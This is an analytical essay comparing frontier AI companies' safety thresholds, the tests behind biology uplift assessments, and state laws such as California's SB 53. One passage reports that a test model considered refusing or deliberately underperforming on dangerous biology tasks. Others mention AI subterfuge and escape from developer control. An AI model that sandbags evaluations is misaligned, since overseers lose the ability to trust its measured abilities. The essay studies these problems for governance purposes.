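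Anthropic still assesses the danger. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's transparency law, and it says this framework includes tiers for cyber offence. In June 2026, it also proposed that governments legally require companies to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore has a cyber threshold in its compliance framework but not in its voluntary policy. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic says there that it will use separate documents where legal requirements go further. Anyone who compared only the companies' voluntary policies would misjudge what Anthropic tests.

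OpenAI, by contrast, has two levels. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model at the Critical level.

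The other two policies have no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Google's cyber threshold would probably cover a model like Astra, because a model that breaks into hardened systems unaided could add to the harm attackers do. But Google has only one critical level for cyber, so its scale could not distinguish such a model from one that only made ordinary criminals more productive. OpenAI's Critical level also describes a different kind of capability. Uplift is about what a person can do with the model, while a model at the Critical level may need a person only to set the goal.

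Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is of an even less familiar kind. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic therefore labels the column "capability or usage threshold". A company could move a model past this threshold without changing the model, by giving it access to more sensitive assets.

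### How fast is too fast?

The companies use numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research, which makes the differences easier to see. Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace its entire research staff at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so two years' progress in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

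OpenAI sets its Critical level at producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. In Anthropic's illustration, five years of progress in one would be a 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, increase. A company whose rate of progress tripled would reach 9^3, or 729-fold, which is well past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's. It could still be Critical by OpenAI's alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures the time between model generations, while Anthropic considers AI capabilities in aggregate.

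The companies also differ, more subtly, over what AI should get credit for. Research might become so much harder that it would slow to half its usual pace without AI tools, but hold steady with them. Anthropic says that this would not cross its threshold, because it is looking for the start of runaway acceleration. OpenAI's lower level, High, is about how much help each researcher gets compared with 2024, so tools good enough to cancel out such a slowdown might well qualify.

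Each company also defines its threshold in terms of its own employees, whether OpenAI's researchers, Anthropic's staff or Google's teams. This is practical because a company can observe them directly. As a result, though, the same model could cross the threshold at one company and not at another whose staff do work that is harder to automate.

### What happens on the other side

Two thresholds with identical wording could still mean different things to the people who apply them if crossing one stops a project and crossing the other only requires someone to write a memo.

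OpenAI's top level in biology and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons cover fairly similar subjects but call for different responses. If a model reaches OpenAI's level, the company's policy requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic also sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do at that point, including security that could keep out very capable attackers, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. The first version of Anthropic's policy was closer to OpenAI's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before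 reaching the next level.

OpenAI's halt may be less absolute in practice than on paper, since with Astra the company paused only some of its internal work. Google has tied some of its levels to computer security. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in September that the higher standard applies to weapons, cyber and manipulation. The other two policies have no threshold for manipulation.

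### Shared headings

The impression that companies agree comes partly from surveys that count what their policies contain. METR's December 2025 survey recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve policies had. All twelve had measures to prevent misuse after release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set how often the company would run tests, and nine had conditions for halting a release. Eight had conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

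METR backs up the count with long quotations and warns that some of the policies differ substantially. The quotations are more useful than the count. The Canadian company Cohere and Elon Musk's xAI both have a heading for "malicious use", but what they cover under it barely overlaps. Cohere's examples are malware and child sexual exploitation, while xAI's are weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons.

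A count can also stay the same while the policies it covers change. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting development based on the version of its policy before the rewrite. The current version still has such conditions, so a new count could give the same result. But Anthropic now promises a delay mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

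*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues and also from December 2025, graded the contents of twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in safety-critical industries and were grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

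The best real policy scored 35%, while an imaginary policy assembled from the companies' best parts scored 52%, so their strengths evidently lie in different places. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, although METR had found conditions for halting development in eight policies. Both findings can be right, because a company can say that it will stop under certain conditions without describing a capability that would make it stop. However, the scores measure how well each policy manages risk, so two companies with the same score may still disagree completely.

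The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for links between thresholds and tests in another comparison, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It found that OpenAI's levels were mostly qualitative and that the policy did not clearly map them to particular tests or scores. The cut-offs that OpenAI published for Astra's biology questions are not part of the threshold, so OpenAI can replace them without changing the threshold's wording.

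So shared headings are weak evidence of shared meaning, though they do show that companies agree on which subjects a respectable policy should cover. In biology the agreement goes somewhat deeper. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Magic, an AI coding company, all distinguish between less skilled people making known weapons and more skilled people making new ones. This distinction varies less between policies than its wording does, and it is a better candidate for a boundary object than the wording of any single policy. Each company defines the people, tasks and baseline for itself, much as the collectors and biologists at Berkeley filled in their maps of California.

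### Why they agree as far as they do

The Frontier Model Forum's practical case for capability thresholds explains why the companies' thresholds share a format. They share subjects partly because of how companies look for threats. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this process for cyberattacks. A company typically starts with the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and one way to find them is to study historical disasters. The Forum mentions the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Companies that start from the same few disasters will tend to cover the same subjects.

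The company must also make assumptions about what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, what the attackers want, and who they are, from novices to the persistent, well-organised groups that often work for states. The Forum leaves these assumptions to each company, and they roughly match the columns of the table in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ. On this account, the method leads companies to agree on subjects but lets them differ on people and circumstances.

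A simpler cause of the agreement is that companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that Meta's policy partly informed its own criteria for which dangers to track, and that it adopted a type of report that parallels Anthropic's. Agreement that spreads by copying is real, but it isn't independent evidence that the shared categories are the right ones.

The differences matter more because some of the companies' commitments depend on what competitors do. Before OpenAI could relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, it would have to decide whether the rival's model was High or Critical, levels that the rival may not use. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on whether competitors have "highly capable" models, which it defines by its own threshold for automated research. If OpenAI announced that a model had reached High in self-improvement, Anthropic would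 learn that the model helped each OpenAI researcher as much as a good assistant would, but it would still have to find out whether the model could replace them.

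## What do evaluators measure when they test for a threshold?

Anyone who tests for "significantly help" has to choose a number, because the phrase doesn't specify one. A group's operationalisation of a threshold is the set of tests, cut-offs and judgements it uses to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons is a useful example because Anthropic has published results for successive models and changed its methods over that time.

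### From a scenario to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the safety document for a model released that May, covers the whole process. Anthropic first chose a scenario in which an attacker needs help through a long series of difficult steps, rather than the answer to a single question. It concentrated on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy does not specify a baseline for known weapons, so Anthropic chose the tools available in 2023.

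Anthropic then collected proxy tests for parts of the scenario. Outside organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, made most of them.

| Test | Made or graded by | Cut-off | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | SecureBio | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above it |
| Two long virus-design tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Under 0.5 rules the ability out, over 0.8 suggests it is present | 0.83 and 0.72 |
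| 33 questions on biological weapons | Deloitte | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Laboratory-research questions in four areas | FutureHouse | Human level in all four | Human level in three |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | SecureBio | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| Uplift trial | Deloitte | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
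| Conversations with biosecurity experts | Deloitte | None, the experts write a report | More risk at some steps, but still critical errors |

These results conflict. Opus 4 beat the virology experts and did well enough on one design task to suggest it had the ability. But on the weapons questions, it scored far below the cut-off and one point lower than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and generally weaker model.

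Anthropic used judgement, not a formula, to combine the results. The team that ran the tests wrote a report, a second internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. They could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders had written most of the questions and graded many of the answers, but Anthropic chose the scenario, set most of the cut-offs and decided how much each result counted.

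### Better than the virologists

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which AI companies share through the Frontier Model Forum, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, and 172 of them need an image. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets a question right only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Experts averaged 22.1% on the full test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the testing of another AI model, reports that they averaged 21.1% on the 107 questions without images.

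Claude models had passed the experts' average before Opus 4 came out. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Evaluators call a test like this saturated. They can still use it to compare how much virology different models know, but every new model passes the cut-off, so they learn nothing new about the threshold from a pass.

The cut-off is also a choice. Anthropic uses the average expert's score. If another company used a top expert's score, a model that scored between the two would exceed Anthropic's cut-off but not the other company's, even if both gave it identical questions.

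Building a weapon also takes much more than the knowledge a high score demonstrates. SecureBio excluded explicitly hazardous material from the test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the result as a measure of risky knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. The threshold concerns what a person can do with a model, but in this test only the evaluator uses the model.

### Uplift trials for successive Claude models

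An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Few companies had run one by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covers, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In the Opus 4 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic divided one group's average score by the other's:

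uplift = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic's analysis had put acceptable uplift at 2.8 or less. Opus 4's result was within that limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, which supports that caution. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 in this trial, because the internet group scored 25%, and even a group of people who all wrote perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4.

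Later trials used different people, a different task and different cut-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic was now testing for its next higher threshold, which then concerned help for state weapons programmes. Deloitte's grading scheme included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the protocol fail.

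| Model | Date | Time allowed | Cut-off for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 days | Uplift over 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | 1.97×, 5.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 days | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 days | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 failures |

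Opus 4.5 nearly reached the uplift cut-off. For the next model, Anthropic changed the other cut-off, on critical failures, from 25% of the possible total to 10%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that, after consulting experts, the company considered the stricter figure a better guide to the difficulties of turning a written protocol into physical work. A good argument for the change is that a protocol with even one critical failure probably won't work. But the change affected the outcome two months later for Mythos Preview, whose average of 4.3 critical failures would have counted as an important signal under the old cut-off but did not under the new one.

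Anthropic also changed which threshold the trial was evidence for. In the documents for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it was the higher threshold. Anthropic then reworded its thresholds, and for Mythos Preview it listed the trial under the lower one, for known weapons, because the virus and the method are already published. But the participants were still biologists with doctorates, and that threshold is about people with far less training.

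By June 2026, the trials had changed again. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using AI models, to construct catastrophic scenarios. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Each redesign was probably an improvement, and using teams is certainly closer to how a serious attack would work. But these changes mean that nobody can put the results for Opus 4 and Mythos 5 on one scale to see how much "help" has grown.

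### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Participants in all of these trials produced documents, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous answers.

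The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

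The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

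The partial results are more favourable to the models. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of those without it. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

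Anthropic took its 2.8 cut-off from an analysis of real-world risk and applied a similar number to written plans, to be conservative. The top of the laboratory range is just below that cut-off, so the trial comes close to ruling out the threshold for mid-2025 models, at least for one typical task. An attack has many tasks, and gains at separate steps can multiply, so three independent steps at 1.4 each would give about 2.7. However, the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case, and the models have improved a great deal since.

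### Three answers about the same model

Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, so evaluators had tested it, alone or in a group of models, in three ways within a few months. The results were quite different. It outperformed virologists on a test of knowledge and helped people write plans that scored two and a half times as high, but it made little measurable difference to who could finish the laboratory work.

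All three results can be correct because the tests measure different things. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is the ability the threshold describes. Comparing each test with the parts of Anthropic's threshold shows which parts the test leaves out.

| Part of the threshold | Virology questions | Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Laboratory trial |
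|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a basic technical background | No person takes part | Hired participants | Novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Creates or obtains a weapon | Answers questions about harmless work | Writes a plan | Does separate tasks with a harmless virus and materials supplied |
| Deploys it | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| With significant help from the model | Model's score compared with experts' | Scores compared with an internet-only group | Success rates compared with an internet-only group |

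The most important gap is between knowing a procedure and being able to carry it out. Much laboratory skill is tacit, and people in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos let them watch someone handle cells, which may teach more than a written description. Anthropic says it is unsure how much tacit skill matters, and that some of the experts it surveyed consider it an overrated barrier. The trial gives those experts some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard.

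A second gap is between what a model can answer and what a novice can get out of it. Experts wrote the virology questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

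The laboratory trial also has limitations, which bias its result in different directions. Participants were given equipment and materials, which made the work easier than a real attack would be. But they had only eight weeks of half-days and were forbidden to do homework, which made it harder than it would be for a determined person with a year to spare.

Small samples can also make results seem to disagree when they don't. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the virology questions, but the people it helped wrote worse protocols, with an average of 6.6 critical failures. The difference may be real, or it may be due to having three days instead of four, or to chance in which ten biologists took part. The Mythos Preview trial had 12 people using the model and six in the internet-only group. Reported results can also change slightly after a trial ends. Anthropic first reported 5.8 failures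 for Opus 4.5, then 5.6 in its next two documents.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without safety training for its expert sessions and uplift trials, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. That version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so deliberate underperformance casts much more doubt on a finding that a model is safe than on a finding that it is dangerous.

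SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, is also working on validity. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a move beyond testing whether a model knows biology, towards testing whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful abilities, though someone will still have to decide how much expansion is meaningful.

### Why a failed test is worth more than a passed one

Most of Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's question sets, are rule-out tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability but not that it has one. Rule-in tests are meant to show that the ability is present. Anthropic finds them much harder to build because they usually require a trial with people.

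Some invented numbers show how differently the two outcomes of a rule-out test should affect an evaluator. Suppose one new model in five has the dangerous ability. Models that have it pass a question set 99% of the time, and models that lack it pass 60% of the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is:

(0.20 × 0.99) ÷ (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 29%

Passing the test raises the chance that a model is dangerous only slightly, from 20% to 29%, while failing lowers it to 0.6%. Once harmless models pass 99% of the time, as dangerous ones do, the test is saturated, and a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

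By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed the lower cut-offs on all six computational biology tasks in Anthropic's tests for the higher threshold. Anthropic reported that its automated tests for that threshold were also largely saturated, and that it was relying mainly on uplift trials and experts' opinions.

Expert opinions also need a scale and a cut-off. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for the known-weapons threshold. For the novel-weapons threshold, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4.

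The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the known-weapons threshold. The scale helps explain this uncertainty, because Anthropic reasoned that a model can significantly help a beginner only if it can give the kind of guidance a typical expert could. If so, a low rating would have shown that the model was below the threshold, but a rating of 2 shows only that it meets one necessary condition. Anthropic admitted in the same document that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

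Even the strongest evidence about Mythos 5 requires a lot of interpretation. Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and asked each pair to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease, a beneficial task that needs some of the same skills as an attack. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' pairs beat all three pairs that had a plant-disease specialist. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

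Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is plausible. But if the two kinds of pair had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five, so six pairs are too few to show how large any remaining advantage is. The time saved is also the graders' estimate, not a comparison with pairs who had no AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the novel-weapons threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models. It treated the model as having the known-weapons ability, but said it was hard to be fully confident of this. Later in 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did have that ability and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of the novel-weapons threshold.

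### Testing a model together

Governments also test these models, often before release. Anthropic has worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect secret information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level figures and guidance, so Anthropic bases safeguards on tests it has not fully seen. Anthropic publishes none of the results.

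The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week to test Opus 4.5 in biology and another week to test Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the centre assessed whether Opus 4.6 could suggest accurate protocols and usable ideas to biology experts "in a national security context". Anthropic itself asked whether the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model could give experts accurate protocols and usable ideas without substantially helping such a programme.

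The company and the centre can work together despite this difference because neither needs the other's definition of "substantially". They do have to agree on which version of the model to test, for how long, and what each will tell the other. Anthropic withholds some sensitive cut-offs and results from the public but gives its complete assessment to the outside partners who test its models before release. Similarly, the trappers and zoologists who worked with the Berkeley museum had to agree on the condition of a specimen but didn't have to agree on its purpose.

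Outside testing is joint work, and Anthropic confirms that outside testers' findings contribute to its release decisions for Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is a boundary object, because Anthropic and the testers share the model, and a government tester could do its part without reading Anthropic's policy.

It is also hard to tell whether the two sides would draw the same conclusion. Judging by its own threshold, Anthropic summarised various outside parties' tests of Opus 4.5 as showing some increase in risk, but not enough to require more protection. The centre might agree, or it might have found the same increase alarming for its own purposes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), third parties also struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies often rely on private tests.

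Outside testers can reduce this uncertainty by publishing their own conclusions. SecureBio promises to disclose which versions of a model it could use and who paid for the work, and to say publicly if its access was inadequate. METR (2026) went further by reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using non-public material that Anthropic provided. The report argued that the risk of catastrophe from models like Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR originally concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

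## Has loose wording helped companies and governments to agree on rules?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and the governor of Illinois signed the third American law to require such a policy in July 2026. Between those dates, officials and lawmakers on two continents wrote thresholds into their own texts without specifying what a model must be able to do to cross them. The loose wording may have made this possible, because it let people agree that each company should name a level of danger even if they could never have agreed on the level themselves.

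They were adopting something that was changing. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026.

### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from six countries and included Amazon, Samsung, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

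The clause is in the passive voice, so it doesn't identify who does the deeming. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, takes this to be the company. Home governments were among the "trusted actors" who would give input on the thresholds "as appropriate", but no company needed their approval.

A company could define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It had to explain its choice and give examples of intolerable situations. One company could set its threshold at a hundred expected deaths and another at a hundred thousand, and both would have met the commitments. The commitments were much stricter about consequences. Each company promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its own threshold.

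According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a workshop on thresholds. Guests included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the non-profit SaferAI and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports "an emerging consensus", but only about the subjects that developers' policies tend to cover, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously.

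The participants agreed on much less beyond that. The organisers noted that the types of threshold under discussion had no universally accepted definitions. They defined a capability threshold as an ability paired with a safeguard, but acknowledged that other people meant only the ability. Several participants found it hard to translate between limits on risk and limits on capability. Some argued that AI was too new for the precise probabilities used in aviation, but others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The participants did accept that every threshold contains a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide that judgement.

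This is close to how Star expected people to use a boundary object. The participants shared a general term, used narrower versions of it in their own work and discussed the differences. Hidden disagreement seems unlikely among these specialists, but they were a small and unusually well-informed group.

### What each text fixes

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It specifies which dangers a company must consider, which Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own thresholds don't cover manipulation. For each danger, a company that signs defines its own tiers of risk, such as OpenAI's "Tier 2" for biology,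 and decides how much risk it will accept.

| Text | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, May 2024 | A company must set thresholds, explain them and act on them | The kind of threshold, its level and the meaning of "intolerable" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a law, July 2025 | Four dangers to assess | The tiers within each danger, and how much risk is acceptable |
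| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The size of a catastrophe, what to publish and when, and fines of up to $1 million | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a state office that can make rules | The same, unless the new office narrows it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | California's definition of catastrophe, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same, but an auditor checks whether the company kept to its policy |

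### SB 53 in detail

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one that later became law, and convened a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. In June 2025 the group recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 turned that advice into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill.

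The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

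- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A risk threshold needs both a size of harm and a probability, but California's law specifies only the size. Its only guide to probability is the word "material". A company might reasonably call a one-in-a-hundred chance of 60 deaths material and a one-in-a-billion chance immaterial, but the law doesn't specify where the cutoff lies between them.

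The definition also differs from the companies' own thresholds in what it covers. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This in effect sets a baseline that moves as textbooks and websites improve, so it is closer to Google's "no generative AI" than to OpenAI's "tools of 2021". A billion-dollar cyberattack may fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, because a human is supervising it. The definition doesn't list automated AI research, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for it.

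A large developer must publish a policy that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature didn't specify how high to set a threshold, which tests to run or which safeguards to apply. Because the policy only has to describe an approach, a company could argue that it need not include its exact cut-offs. The company may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or security, as long as it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

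The company can move its thresholds too. It must review the policy every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change. A state department will advise each year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are out of date, but that review doesn't cover the companies' thresholds.

The words "comply with" have the most force in SB 53. A company that breaks its own policy used to face embarrassment, but now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk or whether it is following its policy, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

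Suppose a company promises strong safeguards for any model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon. It decides that a new model's help isn't meaningful, releases the model without the safeguards and announces that it has followed its policy. If the Attorney General disagrees, the company can defend the announcement as an honest and reasonable reading of the policy, but it can't defend the release that way because the exception covers only statements. The Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that the help was meaningful, though, and the policy doesn't define "meaningful" with a number.

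Under SB 53, a court therefore decides what a company's threshold means, rather than the company itself. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises safeguards at a test score of 60% is clearly in breach if its model scores 61% without them, but it could argue for years about whether a model gives "meaningful help". The 2026 allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 depended on a disputed reading of this kind.

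In the law's opening findings, California's legislature observed that the major developers already published such policies voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently enough. It called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made reporting mandatory but let each company choose what to report against.

Enforcement may also be weak. In its critique *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

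### Sixty deaths and the end of the world

An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is aimed at global disasters. Anthropic says in a footnote that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and that the company's compliance framework covers the statutory meaning.

Anthropic could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model under its voluntary policy and its compliance framework. If it estimated a one-in-fifty chance of an attack that killed 60 people and a one-in-a-million chance of a global disaster, it could honestly call the catastrophic risk very low under the policy, but would have to treat it as material under the framework. A Californian official who read "very low" using the statutory definition of catastrophic risk would be badly misled.

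Anthropic discloses this difference in the footnote, which gives it some legal protection, since the ban on misleading statements isn't limited to documents written for the state. Anthropic also acknowledges a wider problem in its policy, which lets developers choose how to evaluate a threshold. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies, probably including governments, to judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

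### How New York and Illinois followed

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and she signed the new version the following March. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the new version as a substantial overhaul that follows California's law closely. The first version forbade companies to release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and covered some smaller models trained to imitate large ones. The final version dropped both provisions. According to the law firm Davis Polk, companies in both states must instead explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

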